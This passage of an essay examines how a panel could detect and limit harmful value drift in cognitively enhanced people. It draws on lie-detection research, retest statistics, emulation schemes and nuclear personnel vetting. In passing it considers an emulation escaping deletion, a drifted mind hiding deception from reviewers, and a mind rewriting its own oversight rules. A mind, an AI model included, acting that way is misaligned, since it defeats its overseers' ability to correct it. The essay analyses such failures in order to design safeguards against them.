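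The committee did think that polygraphs could deter wrongdoing and produce confessions, partly because people believe they work. An enhanced person who knew the research would probably not share that belief. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

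### Brain scans, eye movements and software

Newer instruments measure the brain more directly but have not solved the problem. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, a study of brain waves, explains why in its introduction, which describes no physiological sign specific to lying, only signs of the effort and emotion that often accompany it.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested how much this matters by scanning 33 people as they played a game for money. In each round, the player saw two ways of dividing a sum, such as $10 for herself and $7 for a partner, or the reverse. She then sent the partner a message about which option would earn the partner more. The partner couldn't see the amounts and had to choose after reading the message, so the player could earn more by lying.

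Researchers trained a computer program to distinguish brain activity during lying from brain activity during truth-telling. When they averaged each person's scans into one image for lying and one for telling the truth, the program identified 79 per cent of the images correctly. On single choices, it scored 57 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The researchers then changed the messages to statements such as "I prefer that you choose option A", which let players be selfish without lying. The program detected selfish choices about as well as it had detected lies, so it had largely learned to detect something that selfishness and lying have in common. After Lee and colleagues retrained it to ignore whatever the two games shared, activity in some brain regions still helped predict lies. This is progress, but it is still far from a test of one person's answer to one question. Detecting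 selfishness would not be enough for the panel either, because someone might be willing to sacrifice strangers for a cause that brings her no benefit.

In *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* (2026), Setionago reports for PsyPost on a later study that found that brain signals differ when people prepare to lie. However, Rustad and Brennen reviewed twenty years of brain-scanning research in *Castles in the Sky?* (2026) and concluded that brain scanning is not suitable as a lie detector. They point out that a result about a group can't show whether a particular person told a particular lie, and that uncooperative people can easily defeat the method.

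Some methods look far more accurate because they are used to answer an easier question. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026), 20 of the 39 participants copied examination questions from a lecturer's computer in a staged theft. Everyone then looked at pictures of details from the theft mixed with similar items, and software classified 37 of the 39 (94.9 per cent) correctly from their eye movements. The polygraph classified 88.2 per cent correctly, but that figure excludes five people about whom the examiner could not reach a conclusion.

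Eye-tracking works in a theft case because the examiners know what happened and innocent people don't. A change in values has no such details to recognise. Eye-tracking might help to show whether a candidate knew about a particular plan, but only if the panel already suspected that plan.

Software can also look for lies in what people write or say. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 computer models and found an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent, against 50 for guessing. That is well above unaided human judgement, but close to the 70 or 71 per cent that trained people achieve with structured methods. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical ones. The search for studies took place in March 2025, so the paper does not cover the much stronger language models released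 since. Still, if people's words contain only weak signs of lying, a more capable model may not do much better.

These programs also tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points on new data, and in some earlier studies a program trained on lies about opinions did no better than chance at detecting lies about intentions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) mentions that signs of deception also vary between individuals and cultures. To train a program for enhanced people, the panel would need many of their statements and would already have to know which were lies. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) describes the lack of suitable data as the field's main obstacle, even for ordinary speakers.

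### What a pass is worth

Harmful drift might be much more common among enhanced people than spying is among government employees, which would make a test more useful. Suppose that 5 per cent of enhanced people have drifted, and that the test catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. The panel can work out what a pass means by imagining 1,000 enhanced people:

1. Fifty of them have drifted. The test catches 40, and ten pass.
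2. The other 950 have not drifted. The test wrongly flags about 143, and about 807 pass.
3. About 817 people pass altogether. Ten of them have drifted, which is 1.2 per cent.

Someone who passes has about a 1.2 per cent chance of having drifted, down from 5 per cent before the test. Someone who fails has about a 22 per cent chance, so nearly four in five of the people who fail have not drifted.

If the panel enhances a whole team, a risk that looked acceptable for one person may be too high, because a single drifted member may be able to do serious harm. Each member has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted and passing anyway (0.05 × 0.20). If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such member in a team of 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent.

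All this assumes that the test still catches 80 per cent of people who have drifted, even though they may understand it very well. If it catches fewer, the figures change quickly:

| Share of drifted people the test catches | Chance that someone who passes has drifted | Chance that at least one drifted person in a group of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 40% | 3.6% | 46% |
| 15% | 5.0% | 58% |
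| 5% | 5.6% | 62% |

If the test flags 15 per cent of drifted people, the same share as of everyone else, a pass leaves the chance of drift unchanged at 5 per cent. If it flags a smaller share of drifted people, a pass slightly raises that chance. This could happen if unchanged people admitted to doubts that worried the examiners, while drifted people kept theirs to themselves.

The panel would not know which row of the table applied. It could measure the catch rate among ordinary people, but it needs the rate among enhanced people. To measure that, it would need enhanced people already known to have drifted, and those would probably be the worst at hiding it. Repeating the test would not help much if a person passed for the same reason each time.

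### Evidence that is harder to stage

The panel might learn more from what a candidate does than from what she says. Levashina's study offers some indirect support. Only 2 per cent of applicants claimed to have used the fictitious government form when they had to say how many times, while 21 per cent claimed to have used the conflict method when they only had to say to what extent. Levashina and colleagues think the difference may arise because the claim about the form was easier to check. But that claim was also more specific, and the study examined only what people said they had done.

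Conduct is most informative when it requires a sacrifice that a drifted person would be unlikely to make. Suppose the founder has promised to pay for a village clinic out of her own savings, and the harvest fails. Suppose also that nine in ten unchanged people would keep paying, but only three in ten drifted people would. If she keeps paying, the chance that she has drifted falls from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. If people in her position knew that their next enhancement depended on paying, nine in ten drifted people might pay as well, and the chance would stay at 5 per cent.

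What she gives up therefore has to be large compared with what she would gain from the panel's trust. This is difficult to ensure, because someone who expected great influence over the world's future might think several years of good behaviour worth it. Her twenty years in the clinics are much harder to explain this way, because nobody had offered her enhancement when she began, but they can't show whether she has changed since.

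The friends and relatives who helped the panel choose her could also report on her after enhancement. Bond and DePaulo excluded judges who already knew the speaker, so their figure of 54 per cent does not apply to a husband or an old friend. Close associates may be especially useful if she has drifted without noticing, because she would have no reason to hide the change. In Pham's study of brain stimulation, relatives described changes in patients' behaviour after surgery.

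Reports from people close to the enhanced person may be less useful if she is hiding something. *Forewarned is forearmed* (2025), a study of brain activity in pairs of people, suggests that people who are closer trust each other more and are less alert to deception. A husband might also depend on her income or not want to believe that she has changed. The panel could ask for reports from people who like her less, such as a former colleague whose project she closed, though some of them will have grudges.

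Enhanced colleagues could follow work that is beyond the examiners. If the founder says a new drug is safe, a colleague of similar ability could check her calculations and might notice that she had left out an inconvenient result. That could expose a false factual claim that the examiners would have accepted. But the colleague may be no better than the examiners at judging what she cares about. Aamodt and Custer found no link between education and skill at detecting lies, although they did not study enhanced people.

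The colleague's values could also have changed. If both women had the same treatment and it weakened their concern for strangers in the same way, each might see nothing wrong with the other's plans. A panel could reduce this risk by using reviewers who had a different procedure or a smaller enhancement. But reviewers with a smaller enhancement would understand less of her work, and the first person to reach a new level would have no equals to review her.

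## Enhancing in steps and checking after each one

If the clinic founder paused at an IQ of 150 on her way to 195, about three million living people would be at least as able as she was, and some of them could join the panel. The panel could also learn from each step before judging the next.

A gain of 50 points might take ten steps of five points each. A cautious panel would work like this:

1. It measures the candidate's baseline several times before anyone touches her brain.
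2. Doctors make a small enhancement.
3. Everyone waits for delayed effects to appear.
4. The panel repeats the baseline tests and asks people who know her what has changed.
5. It compares the results with limits it wrote down beforehand, then decides to go on, stop or reverse the last step, if the method allows that.

The panel can't use the scores that got her selected as her baseline. People who come top of a test usually owe part of their score to luck and do slightly worse the next time. How much worse depends on the test's retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores when they take it twice. If she scored 2.67 SD above the mean on a test with a reliability of 0.85, her expected score next time would be 0.85 × 2.67, or 2.27 SD. She would seem to have lost 0.4 SD of concern for humanity without changing. The panel should select her with one round of testing and take the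 baseline from later rounds.

No one knows how long the waiting period should be. Impulse-control disorders in Parkinson's patients often took about two years or more to appear. If the panel enhanced the founder every six months, a change that slow would appear only after three more steps, and the panel could not tell which step had caused it. Waiting two years each time would reduce this problem, but ten steps would then take twenty years.

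Small steps don't guarantee small changes either. Her concern for others could hold steady through nine steps and collapse at the tenth, and the panel would see no warning in the first nine results.

### Copies, saved versions and less enhanced examiners

The most detailed schemes for staged enhancement are about brain emulations. In the twelfth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an institution that tries each enhancement on a few emulations first. Emulations without the enhancement then check those that have it for damage to their motives. If they find none, more emulations receive it and the group moves on to the next enhancement. The less enhanced emulations keep authority over the more enhanced ones.

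Enhancing in steps partly solves the problem of examiners who can't follow the person they examine. An unenhanced human may be very bad at judging a mind ten steps ahead, but an emulation nine steps ahead should be able to follow most of what that mind says.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, relies more on the ability to copy software. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. The operators could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while watching the software directly. Once they trusted the saved version, they could copy it as many times as they needed. Each copy's values might change with experience, so it would agree beforehand to let the operators delete it after a limited time and replace it with a fresh copy.

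Suppose the operators want to know whether an emulation of the clinic founder would secretly put a drug in the water supply to prevent murders. They could give each of a thousand copies a different version of that choice, and every copy would be facing it for the first time. A living woman can be tested this way only once, because afterward she will remember the test and suspect the next strange opportunity.

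The weakness of Shulman's method is that it keeps values stable by keeping the mind from changing. A copy that lasts a week can't do ten years of research unless somebody saves what it has learned, and the new saved version will include anything else that changed during the week. Enhancement also replaces a tested version with an untested one. Shulman expects most experimental changes to an emulation to leave it impaired or mentally ill, so the operators would have to delete many failures to find a few successes. He also warns that fierce competition could force people to adopt changes that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. A panel with a rival would face similar pressure to shorten its waiting periods.

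Deletion also needs the emulation's consent, and people disagree about whether they would survive it. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An emulation that expected deletion to kill it might agree to a test and then try to escape before the test ended.

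A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggested how a single mind could use this approach while improving itself. Before each change, the mind would leave behind an earlier version that could examine the new one and undo the change. The reader thought this would work much better if the changed mind stayed honest with its examiner, and conceded that undoing a change might mean ending the version that had it.

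Nobody can save, copy or restore a living person, so the panel would need substitutes for a saved copy. It could record long interviews with the founder before the first step and keep her letters and diaries. These would preserve some of what she thought, but the panel couldn't later ask her earlier self a new question, as it could with a saved emulation.

Less enhanced examiners are easier to arrange. The panel could enhance three groups, each one step behind the one before it. When the founder reached 160, the second group would be at 155 and the third at 150. People in the second group could follow nearly all her work and would know from recent experience what the last step had felt like. If she began to change two years after a step, the panel could warn the people behind her or cancel their next enhancement. But somebody would always have to go first, and the founder would have to accept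 the authority of people slightly less able than herself.

### How large a change a retest can detect

If the founder's score falls after a step, the panel has to decide whether she has changed or the test has simply given a different result. Psychotherapists have the same difficulty when a patient seems to improve. In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed a measure for such cases, the reliable change index:

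RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − r)))

Here x₁ is the first score, x₂ is the second and r is the retest reliability. The denominator is the typical difference between two scores when the person hasn't changed. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so it counts as a reliable change.

With a reliability of 0.85, which is good for a personality test, the typical difference is √(2 × 0.15), or 0.55 SD. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.07 SD, and the founder's score would have to fall by more than that to trigger an alarm in a single comparison.

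Now suppose that each of ten steps lowers her concern for humanity by 0.3 SD. If her scores followed her concern exactly, every step would pass when the panel compared it with the one before. Because scores also vary by chance, the actual chances of an alarm are these:

| Step | Total fall since the baseline | Chance of an alarm, compared with the step before | Chance of an alarm, compared with the baseline |
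|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 SD | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.6 SD | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.2 SD | 8% | 59% |
| 6 | 1.8 SD | 8% | 91% |
| 10 | 3.0 SD | 8% | over 99% |

If the panel compares each step only with the previous one, at least one of the ten comparisons will probably raise an alarm. But a candidate who hadn't changed at all would also have nearly a one-in-four chance of raising one, so the panel might blame a bad day, especially if the next comparison looked normal. Over the ten steps, a woman who started out more caring than 93 per cent of people would have become less caring than 93 per cent.

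Comparing every result with the baseline is much better, though still slow. An alarm becomes more likely than not only at the fourth step, when she has already lost 1.2 SD. The panel could speed this up by testing her four times at the baseline and four times after each step, then comparing the averages. If the errors are independent, this halves the threshold to 0.54 SD. The chance of an alarm is then 59 per cent at the second step and 91 per cent at the third. Taking all four tests in the same week would help less, because a bad mood could lower every score.

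Adding more kinds of test also makes false alarms more likely. If the panel tracked 20 independent traits, a candidate who had not changed would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at each retest. The panel should therefore choose beforehand a few measures that can stop the enhancement, and use the others to decide what to investigate.

### When enhancement changes the test

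These calculations assume that the test measures the same thing after enhancement as it did before. Suppose a questionnaire asks the founder to rate her concern for all humans from 1 to 5. Before enhancement, she compares herself with her neighbours and answers 5. Afterwards, she understands much better how many people need help and how little she does for most of them, so she answers 3. Her concern may be as strong as before, but she now judges it by a higher standard.

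The opposite mistake, missing a real fall in her concern for others, is more dangerous. If the correlation of 0.37 between general ability and recognising emotions is causal and holds for large gains, 50 extra IQ points would raise her score on an emotion-recognition test by about 1.2 SD (0.37 × 3.33). If the panel used that test to track her concern, the rise could hide a fall of about 1.2 SD, or four of the 0.3 SD steps.

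The reliable change index can't detect either mistake, because its reliability figure comes from ordinary people who took the test twice without becoming far more intelligent in between.

One partial remedy is to ask her to rate her former self again. If she once gave herself a 5 but now gives both her former and her present self a 3, she has probably changed her scale rather than her concern. This test depends on her memory and honesty. The panel could also rely more on records that don't use a scale, such as how often she visits the clinics and whether she still changes her plans when a farmer objects.

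A control group would help with other sources of error. Suppose the panel approves 40 candidates and draws lots, so that 20 start now and 20 wait. Both groups take the same tests on the same dates. If concern for humanity falls by 0.2 SD in both, the cause is probably something they share, such as growing older, tiring of the questions or living under constant observation. If it falls only in the enhanced group, the panel has much stronger evidence that the enhancement caused it.

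Groups can also reveal smaller changes than one person's scores can. If measurement error is the main source of variation, two groups of 20 would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of half an SD. But an average can hide the person the panel most needs to find. If 19 people stayed the same and one fell by 3 SD, the group's average would fall by only 0.15 SD.

The waiting group also cannot show whether enhancement has changed what the questions mean to people, since its own members still understand them in the old way. The enhanced group may be more powerful and more isolated as well as more intelligent, so the panel would learn what the whole experience does to people but not which part of it to fix. An emulation would allow a cleaner comparison, since the operators could enhance one copy, leave another alone and give both the same life.

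### Agreeing to one step at a time

A thought experiment well known among writers on AI risk suggests that the panel can't count on the founder to refuse to continue if her values begin to slip. It begins when someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can foresee what he would do.

In another version, the pill weakens Gandhi's reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent and comes with a million dollars. He could save many lives with the money, and he would hardly be dangerous with 99 per cent of his reluctance left, so he takes the pill, and then receives the same offer again.

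Suppose he starts with 100 points of reluctance and each pill removes one. At 100, he thinks it would be safe to go down to 95 but no further. At 95, he has changed slightly, and 90 looks as safe to him as 95 did before. At 90, he feels the same way about 85. If this continues, he reaches zero after a hundred pills, having agreed to each one, even though that outcome would have horrified him at the start.

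A real person wouldn't inevitably go down this slope. An enhanced founder might notice where it was leading and stop, and some changes in her values might make her more careful. But the panel can't rely on that, so it would be safer to set the limit at the start and let someone else enforce it.

The same problem affects the examiners in Bostrom's scheme. If every enhancement weakens concern for strangers a little, examiners at the ninth level will compare the tenth with themselves and find hardly any difference. Unenhanced members would notice a much larger gap, but they are the least able to understand what the people at the top are doing. A panel therefore needs examiners just below the founder to explain her work and unenhanced examiners to compare her conduct with the original limits.

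The reader who suggested leaving an earlier version behind made a similar proposal, in which a much older version advises an intermediate one that can still undo changes. In the same comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, the reader thought that some version of the mind must be free to rewrite the arrangement, or it would eventually become a "stupid broken formality". The worry is reasonable, because rules written for someone with an IQ of 145 may make little sense at 195. But if the newest version can rewrite the rules, the limit can shift along with everything else. A compromise would be to let the founder propose changes and let unenhanced people decide.

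### What a pilot study can prove

Before enhancing anyone who would hold great power, the panel might try the procedure on a small group. Suppose 20 people go through it and none of them shows harmful drift. If the true rate of drift is p, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

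If none of 20 people drift, the upper limit on the rate of drift is about 14 per cent. The pilot would make rates much above that unlikely, but one person in eight could still be at risk. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives the approximate limit when no one drifts, which is about 5 per cent for 60 people and 1 per cent for 300.

All these figures hold only if the panel notices every case of drift. If its tests catch only 40 per cent of people who have drifted, the limit after a clean pilot of 20 people rises from 14 to 35 per cent, and bringing it down to 1 per cent would take a clean pilot of about 750.

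The result also applies only to the enhancement that the group received. If 300 people gained five points each without drift, the panel would know little about what happens to someone who goes from 190 to 195. Even if the panel had shown that each of ten steps carried a risk of at most 1 per cent, the total risk could be nearly 10 per cent.

A large pilot could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If enhancement made 2 per cent of people's values drift harmfully, a pilot of 300 people would produce about six such cases. It would also be hard to find 300 brilliant people with outstanding records of altruism.

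It might be safer to begin with volunteers of average ability. Someone who went from 100 to 150 would gain as much as the founder but end up no more able than millions of people already alive. The panel would then have its first direct evidence of what a 50-point gain does to an adult's values, and if one of the volunteers became callous, ordinary institutions could probably cope. The results would be better than any evidence now available, though they wouldn't cover the range above 150 or the power and isolation that come with it.

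### What happened to people with security clearances

There is no record of enhanced people to study, but governments have long experience of vetting people, trusting them and checking them again. An employee has to pass a background investigation to receive an American security clearance. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 people involved in espionage or closely related offences, 186 of whom committed what she calls classic espionage, which usually means passing secrets to a foreign government.

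When they began, 134 of the 186 held a clearance, and another ten used secrets from an earlier clearance. So 144, or 77 per cent, had passed the vetting at some point. Another 20 relied on an accomplice who had access.

These 144 people are a tiny share of everyone the government trusted. According to the Moynihan Commission, which examined government secrecy, more than 3.2 million people held clearances in 1993 alone. Even if nobody else had ever held one, the known spies would be about one in 22,000. The true share is uncertain, because many more people held clearances over those seven decades, and Herbig thinks there are undoubtedly spies who haven't been caught or publicly named. Still, most people who passed the vetting apparently kept their promise.

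Herbig does not count how many of the spies were loyal at first and changed later, so that number is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed spies, most of them in prison. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that none of the 30 or so who agreed to talk had entered a position of trust intending to spy. That suggests they changed later, but the spies chose whether to take part, and a convicted spy has a reason to say that he was loyal at the start.

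Some spies were already disloyal when they were vetted. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and she recruited her fellow student Ana Montes soon afterwards. In 1985 the two women travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests. Vetting failed to reveal Montes's existing loyalties, and she became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for about 17 years.

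Even when people did begin later, their deepest values may not have changed. Money was the only or main motive for about half of the 209 offenders in Herbig's study. A man who sells secrets to pay his debts may love his country as much as he ever did, but have discovered that he had overestimated that love. About a quarter acted mainly from loyalty to another country or cause, which looks more like a difference in values, though some of them had that loyalty from the beginning.

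Heuer says in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75 per cent of the Americans with clearances arrested for espionage over twenty years had volunteered or followed a close friend who had, rather than being pressured by a foreign agent. For the panel, this suggests that keeping dangerous people away from the founder would not be enough, because she might change course on her own.

The timing of the panel's checks also matters, because many spies began spying during a personal crisis. A third of the 209 had reportedly been struggling with debt, and about one in ten had serious trouble in their marriage. Herbig had to rely mostly on press reports and court papers, was missing a lot of information, and had no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom also have debts and unhappy marriages. Her figures therefore can't predict who will spy, but they do suggest testing the founder again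 after a divorce, a bereavement or a bitter public attack, without waiting for the next scheduled retest.

Colleagues and relatives might not notice much. The reports mention radically different behaviour before or during the spying in only 29 of the 209 cases, although some changes probably went unrecorded. Of the 155 people who passed information, 56 kept doing so for at least five years.

Repeated checks did sometimes work. Jim Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He later blamed an expensive divorce. He did badly on a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led investigators to look into his travel and finances. They arrested him 13 months after the test. By then he had given the Russians the names and assignments of every CIA trainee he had worked with.

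## Limiting the harm if someone's values change

The Russians already had the trainees' names by the time investigators arrested Jim Nicholson. Likewise, if a panel is slow to notice that an enhanced person's values have changed, the harm will already be done unless the panel had limited what that person could do.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a well-designed institution to limit this harm. The institution is the third of their conditions, but they don't describe it. At a minimum, it would have to prevent serious harm even if some of its enhanced members had stopped caring about other people, while still letting the rest work. Locking the clinic founder in a library would be safe, but it would also prevent her from doing the work she was enhanced to do.

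### One person or several

Enhancing a group would give the founder companions and colleagues who can follow her work. Whether it also makes everyone else safer depends on how many members must agree before the group can do something dangerous, such as releasing a newly designed virus to spread immunity.

Suppose five members each have a 5 per cent chance of harmful drift. If their changes are independent, the chance that enough of them have drifted for those members to act is easy to calculate. That chance is very different if part of the risk is shared. In the last column of this table, each member's risk is still 5 per cent, but 2 percentage points of it come from a flaw in the procedure that would change all five at once.

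| Members who must agree | Chance that enough have drifted, independent risks | Chance that enough have drifted, partly shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 16% |
| Three of the five | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| All five | about 1 in 3 million | 2.0% |

A group in which any member can act alone is more dangerous than a single enhanced person. Requiring three members to agree greatly reduces the risk from members' values changing independently, but no voting rule can bring the total risk below the 2 per cent that all members share, even with another fifty members.

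Requiring everyone's agreement also lets one member whose values have drifted block a vaccine that the world needs. A reasonable compromise is to let any member halt a dangerous project for a few weeks, but require approval from several members and outsiders to start one. This works only when a delay does little harm, which would not be the case during an epidemic.

Several people's values can change in the same way for reasons other than a flawed procedure. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her, a few months after the Indian army attacked the holiest Sikh temple. Both were Sikhs, and one was a favourite of hers. A second guard is supposed to protect against the first, but the same event had turned both men against her.

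Choosing members from different countries, religions and professions would make this less likely, but it would not protect against a treatment that weakened compassion in people whatever their background. Members would also need to be enhanced by different methods, which the panel would have to test separately. This would make the panel less vulnerable to a flaw in any one method, but each method would be tested on fewer people. If a pilot of 60 people in which no one showed drift were split across three methods, the upper limit on each method's rate of drift would rise from about 5 to about 14 per cent.

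A group can also fail by acting as a bloc, even if none of its members' values have changed. Five kind, impatient people might cover for one another because they all find the panel slow. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that a close early group would wrongly persuade society to let it develop dangerous AI. He also thinks AI companies might try to recruit the whole group.

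A bloc of enhanced people would get most of its power from others needing its work, so it would keep that power even if unenhanced people had most of the votes. If only five people understood how to make a drug that millions depended on, they could get their way by threatening to stop making it. The institution could spread enhanced people across several laboratories with separate funders, and rely only on things that ordinary staff could run without them. It should still let them socialize freely, since loneliness is one of the dangers it is trying to avoid.

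### Advice that nobody else can follow

The institution might let enhanced people advise while officials decide. A bad plan would then need approval from an official with ordinary motives, and voters could still remove that official.

However, an adviser can control a decision without making it. If the founder gives a health minister three vaccines to choose from, the minister can choose only among options the founder thought of and was willing to mention. If the founder's last twenty recommendations were excellent, the minister may not read the next one very carefully.

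Some advice is easy to check even when it was hard to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. Computers can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust its author. Officials could accept results like these even from someone whose values had changed completely.

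They could not check "this superintelligence will be trustworthy" in the same way. Somebody would first have to define "trustworthy" precisely, and a proof based on the wrong definition would be worthless. Unenhanced officials would have as much trouble checking a solution from enhanced people as one from an AI. The enhanced people are supposed to differ from the AI in that they mean well, so outside review of their most important advice would rely on their good intentions, even though it was meant to protect against those intentions changing.

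Reviewers could still catch some deception by redoing randomly chosen parts of the work. If an argument has 100 steps and one contains a deliberate error, redoing ten steps gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. This assumes the reviewers can follow every step. If they can't, a clever deceiver would put the error in a step they don't understand.

Giving the same question to two enhanced teams that have no contact, and investigating wherever their answers differ, would help more. This would expose one dishonest team, though not two that had drifted in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many enhanced researchers working for years or decades after a halt to frontier AI development, which leaves time for such a slow review, but people in a race would probably skip it.

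### Agreements that outsiders can enforce

Parfit's nobleman protected his ideals by giving his wife the power to hold him to them. An enhanced person could make a similar agreement, but it would protect people only if someone else controlled something she needed, such as money, laboratory access or her next enhancement.

Punishing an enhanced person after she does harm is a poor substitute for limiting her power beforehand. Benson-Tilsen notes that society might struggle to understand what enhanced people were doing, or even to carry out a punishment. Outsiders are in a stronger position before they give her authority, so they could make it expire every six months unless they renewed it. If it lasted until someone revoked it, she could hold on to it just by keeping them arguing.

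Every agreement of this kind also needs a rule for emergencies, when people will most want to ignore the agreement. The American scheme for vetting people who handle nuclear weapons is weak on this point. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes its rules as describing "a peacetime program" whose procedures may be impractical in war. Unscreened people might therefore control the weapons in a crisis.

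### How the United States vets people who handle nuclear weapons

The scheme, called the Personnel Reliability Program, dates from the early 1960s. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes how the program worked at the time. Candidates had to pass a background investigation, a medical screening and an interview with an official, who then certified them. Officials continued to evaluate them and could remove them temporarily or permanently.

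Abrams reports that in 1975 the program covered 119,625 people and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 per cent. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9 per cent. Drug abuse was the most common reason over the whole period, at 30 per cent of removals. Abrams thinks drug testing and a stricter policy from 1981 were the main cause of the decline.

If enhanced people lost their certification at 3 per cent a year, a group of 20 would lose about five members in ten years. The real rate could be quite different, since a panel would be unlikely to choose heavy drug users. But an institution should expect to remove some people, and removal would achieve less than it does with missile crews, because an officer who loses his certification also loses access to the missiles, while an enhanced person would keep her intelligence.

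The program has also missed people who were about to become violent. Four men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State made news in the year from January 1989. One shot himself on guard duty, and the other three killed seven people between them. All four had held certification, and according to Abrams, recent reviews had found no problem that might have led to their removal. Abrams singled out the base because of these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the vetting failed.

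People around two of the men had noticed warning signs. One had talked about suicide and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but his colleagues told investigators he was always joking. The other drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he would have no problem killing someone. None of this reached the program's supervisors, and a senior official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted anyone to a problem. This is worrying for any panel that relies on enhanced people's friends to report concerns.

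*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) describes a later case involving a whole group. Missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared answers to tests on handling launch orders. The cheating began as early as November 2011 and lasted two years. Four junior officers passed most of the answers around, and the rest either cheated or knew and said nothing. Investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drugs.

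The Air Force investigated 100 officers and cleared nine, as Garamone (2014) reports in *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal*. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so nearly half were involved. Sharing test answers is far less serious than being willing to sacrifice strangers, and investigators found no cheating at the other two missile bases. Still, dozens of vetted, unenhanced people kept a secret from their commanders for two years.

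An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) put part of the blame on the tests. Officers' careers had come to depend on their scores, so they wanted the highest marks possible, whether or not the questions measured anything useful. An enhanced person whose freedom depended on her scores would be under far more pressure.

The same review concluded that the reliability program "does not achieve its intended purpose". Commanders were so afraid of failing an inspection that they suspended people for a sprained ankle or an eye appointment. Some staff avoided medical care they needed because they didn't want to let their teams down. Commanders thought stress at work or at home was a much greater danger than medication, but the paperwork focused on medical records.

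The department then simplified the rules. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* reports that inspectors now rely more on interviews and less on files. Officials at one missile or bomber wing said this had made staff more comfortable admitting mistakes. In 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security staff whom the program had once removed or turned down, and found 2,628 of them eligible. Some had recovered from an illness, so the earlier decisions were not all wrong, but the result is a good argument for letting people appeal.

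Nobody knows how much harm the program has prevented. No one has ever launched an American nuclear weapon without authorization, but a launch also requires codes and several people acting together. The program's record supports such barriers more than it does trusting the people who passed the vetting.

### What enhanced people could ask for themselves

So far the institution has treated the founder as a possible threat. She may also have risked her health for strangers, and she has claims against the institution.

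Her consent is one difficulty, because she can't know what she is agreeing to become. The panel can tell her the risks, ask again before every step, and let her stop without giving a reason. This protects her, though each new consent comes from someone the previous step may have changed.

Candidates may also feel pressured. If the panel tells a kind woman that humanity may die without her help, she may not feel free to refuse. In *New cause area* (2026), a forum post, Benson-Tilsen warns of a related danger. He wants a "motivational firewall" between the hope of benefiting humanity and people's choices about enhancement, so that nobody uses that hope to coerce them. A panel recruiting altruists to save the world could hardly keep the two separate, but it could at least ensure that candidates lose nothing by refusing and have someone outside the project advise each of them.

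One participant in that debate proposed offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also volunteer to have their character improved, but admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement. The offer is also less voluntary than it sounds if people want the intelligence badly enough.

Privacy becomes a problem because the monitoring has no obvious end. A missile officer gives up some privacy for as long as he has the job, but the founder will still be enhanced at eighty. Monitoring would also expose her husband's messages and her children's troubles, though they never applied for anything. Experience in the nuclear program suggests that monitoring everything can backfire, because people start avoiding doctors. The panel could leave her medical and family life alone, give her a doctor who reports only an immediate danger to others, and concentrate on her money, her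 laboratory and her dealings with officials. If she gave up all her influence, the panel should monitor her much less.

She should also be free to leave the work. In the nuclear program, removal is not meant as a punishment, and staff can ask for a temporary break when they are under strain. The Department of Defense review reported that some people abused this by claiming stress to escape unpleasant duties. A panel should tolerate that so that someone who notices she no longer cares about strangers can say so and leave. If she would lose her freedom by admitting it, she will keep quiet and stay.

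Some of her obligations must continue after she leaves the work. The panel could reasonably require her to keep dangerous discoveries secret and to accept some checks if she joined a weapons laboratory or a rival government. She should know those terms before the first step.

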